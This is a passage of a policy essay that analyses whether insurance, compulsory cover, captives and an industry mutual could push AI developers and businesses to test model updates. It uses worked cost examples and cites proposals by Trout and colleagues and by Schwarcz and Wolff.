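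Suppose there is a 2% chance of a claim, the insurer could prove the breach half the time, and the cover is worth $10 million. The expected loss of insurance cover from breaking the rule is then 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $100,000. If testing and delay cost $300,000, the business does better by ignoring the rule unless its certificate is worth more than $200,000. A single large customer could make it worth that much. If losing the certificate created a 25% chance of losing a contract worth $1 million in profit, the certificate's value, *v*, would be $250,000.

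Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them help the insurer:

| Assumption | Insurance part | Compared with a $300,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $100,000 | Too little |
| The insurer can always prove a breach | $200,000 | Too little |
| The chance of a claim doubles to 4% | $200,000 | Too little |
| The cover at stake is $30 million | $300,000 | Break-even |
| Only half of provable breaches count, because the rest did not contribute to the loss | $50,000 | Far too little |
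| The policy ends in three months, so the chance of a claim is 0.5% | $25,000 | Far too little |

Better logs and hardware attestation mainly raise *q*, so even perfect evidence would not be enough in this example. Laws lower *q* when they protect a business whose breach did not cause its loss, as German and UK laws often do.

The insurer may do better by making it cheaper to comply. If the $300,000 comes from 30 days of delay at $10,000 a day, a five-day review would cost the business $50,000, and the original $100,000 would be enough. Approving a plan for future changes in advance could remove nearly all the delay.

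The retailer has little financial reason to prefer either complying or skipping the checks. The $500 limit saves it $200,000 a year, so waiting 30 days costs about $16,400. An assessment might cost another $10,000, for a total of $26,400. Suppose the higher limit then leads to $50,000 a year in wrong payments, which the policy would otherwise cover in full. If the insurer has a 50% chance of proving that the retailer never submitted its test results, the retailer can expect to lose $25,000 by not submitting them. Shoppers don't care about its certificate, so *v* is close to zero.

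For a shipowner, the same formula strongly favors complying. Once a classification society suspends a ship's class, the insurer doesn't have to prove what the owner did, and a ship without valid certificates earns nothing, so an owner who doesn't comply depends mainly on the society not finding out. If a ship earns $20,000 a day, 60 days without certificates cost the owner $1.2 million, not counting any lost insurance money.

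The formula assumes that businesses care only about averages. A company that would go bankrupt from a $10 million loss might pay far more than $100,000 to keep its cover. But a manager who is sure the new model is safe may estimate the chance of a claim at 0.2% instead of 2%, which reduces the insurance part to $10,000.

### Where the pressure disappears

An outside insurer can't require checks from a developer that buys no cover or insures itself. Trout notes that companies such as Google and Microsoft already use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive could demand tests before a model update, but it answers to the same managers who want the update. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for claims because they can't buy enough cover. Anthropic is reportedly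 paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. In these cases insurers were unwilling to offer enough cover, so the developers have no outside underwriter to satisfy on those risks.

Competition between insurers limits how strict each one can be. A strict insurer has to compensate customers for testing and delay, but the most it can offer is free insurance. In the earlier pricing example, the agent's premium was $62,500, so even free insurance would not compensate a business for $300,000 of delay, and the customer would choose an insurer with a less strict rule. Schwarcz and Wolff report that, to avoid upsetting clients, many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires instead of more accurate assessments.

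Trout and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to be worst when insurers are competing hard for business. They want reinsurers, which insure insurers, to insist on minimum standards. Reinsurers have influence because cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums on to them. But reinsurers also compete with one another, and Trout and colleagues blame them for tolerating lax underwriting.

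**Losses beyond a company's assets.** A company with $2 million in assets can't lose more than $2 million, even if it causes $10 million of harm. In the model, its *L* is effectively $2 million, and the insurance part falls from $100,000 to $20,000. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Companies with the fewest assets therefore have the weakest reason to protect their insurance cover, although the people they injure may have no other source of compensation.

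Insurance can fail when one update causes many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents that all depend on the same developer, each for a premium of $62,500 a year. If a faulty update leads every policyholder to claim $100,000, the insurer owes $100 million but collects only $62.5 million in premiums that year. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding upstream failures from coverage, which would protect the insurer from these claims. But the insurer would then lose its influence over whether anyone tested the developer's updates, and much of its interest in the matter.

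**Harm to people outside the contract.** An insurer pays what its customer legally owes, which can be much less than the harm done. Suppose the friendlier instructions cause the agent to reject 10,000 valid refund requests of $30 each. Shoppers lose $300,000, but few will sue over $30, so the insurer may never receive a claim. The retailer gains from the mistake. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue more generally in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without legal liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

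Refusing a claim may also hurt the wrong person. If a retailer's AI agent exposes a customer's private records after an unapproved change, the insurer refuses to pay, and the retailer goes bankrupt, the customer may get nothing because of a change they knew nothing about.

### Compulsory cover and its objections

A law could address the first of these problems by requiring businesses to have insurance in order to operate. A business that broke a policy condition could then lose its right to operate as well as its chance of a payout, as a shipowner does when a ship loses class. Trout prefers a narrow, deep and restrictive mandate to a broad, shallow and permissive one. His version would apply to a few major AI developers, cover catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and bar companies from using their own captive insurers.

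Under that proposal, the retailer would not have to insure its refund agent. This seems sensible, because requiring every business to insure small losses would give insurers a captive market, and those selling the cheapest policies would probably ask the fewest questions. A broad mandate would affect modifications only if it included minimum rules on testing, which the government would have to write and update.

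A mandate also has to specify whether victims are paid when a business breaks a condition of its policy. In the UK, a motor insurer must generally pay people its customer injures even if the customer broke the terms, and can then try to recover the money from the customer. AI insurance could work the same way. The threat of having to repay the insurer would still deter a wealthy developer, but it would have much less effect on a company with $2 million in assets.

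Trout hopes a mandate would lead developers to form a mutual. Like members of the nuclear operators' mutual, they would pay premiums according to their risk and share the cost of safety research that none would fund alone. They would also have a strong reason to check one another's updates, since one developer's disaster would cost them all money and might turn the public against the industry. No single member would control the board, so the mutual would be more independent than a captive.

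A mutual could require each member to submit test results before a major model update, and send its own engineers to check them. But it would have very few members, so one disaster might exhaust its funds. Those members would also be competitors, with reasons to hide information or to slow each other down by demanding more tests. Under American law, insurers are exempt from many antitrust rules but not those on boycotts, and Trout notes that the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude an AI company. It would therefore need clear and reasonable grounds to expel a member that kept skipping tests.

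Charging more may not be enough to delay a release either. Suppose a developer pays the mutual $100 million a year and could earn a 40% discount, worth $40 million. That is the largest difference Trout and colleagues report for nuclear plants. If the developer earns $1 billion a month, and delaying a new model by a month costs it 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose $50 million by waiting and would rather pay the full premium. To delay the release, the mutual would need a stronger sanction than price.

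Trout suggests that if developers refused to form a mutual, governments could make insurers offer the cover through a joint company. He expects higher premiums and a more adversarial relationship with developers, but the company's staff would not work for the developers they inspect. Neither a joint company nor a mutual could cover the largest disasters, so Trout and colleagues look to the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, as a model. Under the Act, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the industry together pays about the next $13 billion, and the government provides the last layer. Public money can bring back moral hazard, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme has done so.

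Schwarcz and Wolff would focus on regulation instead, adding early audits and tests to the compulsory reports they favour. Trout also wants more transparency and clearer liability, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much to expect from insurers once those rules exist. Lawmakers could, however, treat insurance as a reason to put off writing the rules. Schwarcz and Wolff describe this happening in cybersecurity, where the US government spent years hoping that insurers would collect data on attacks. It did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.
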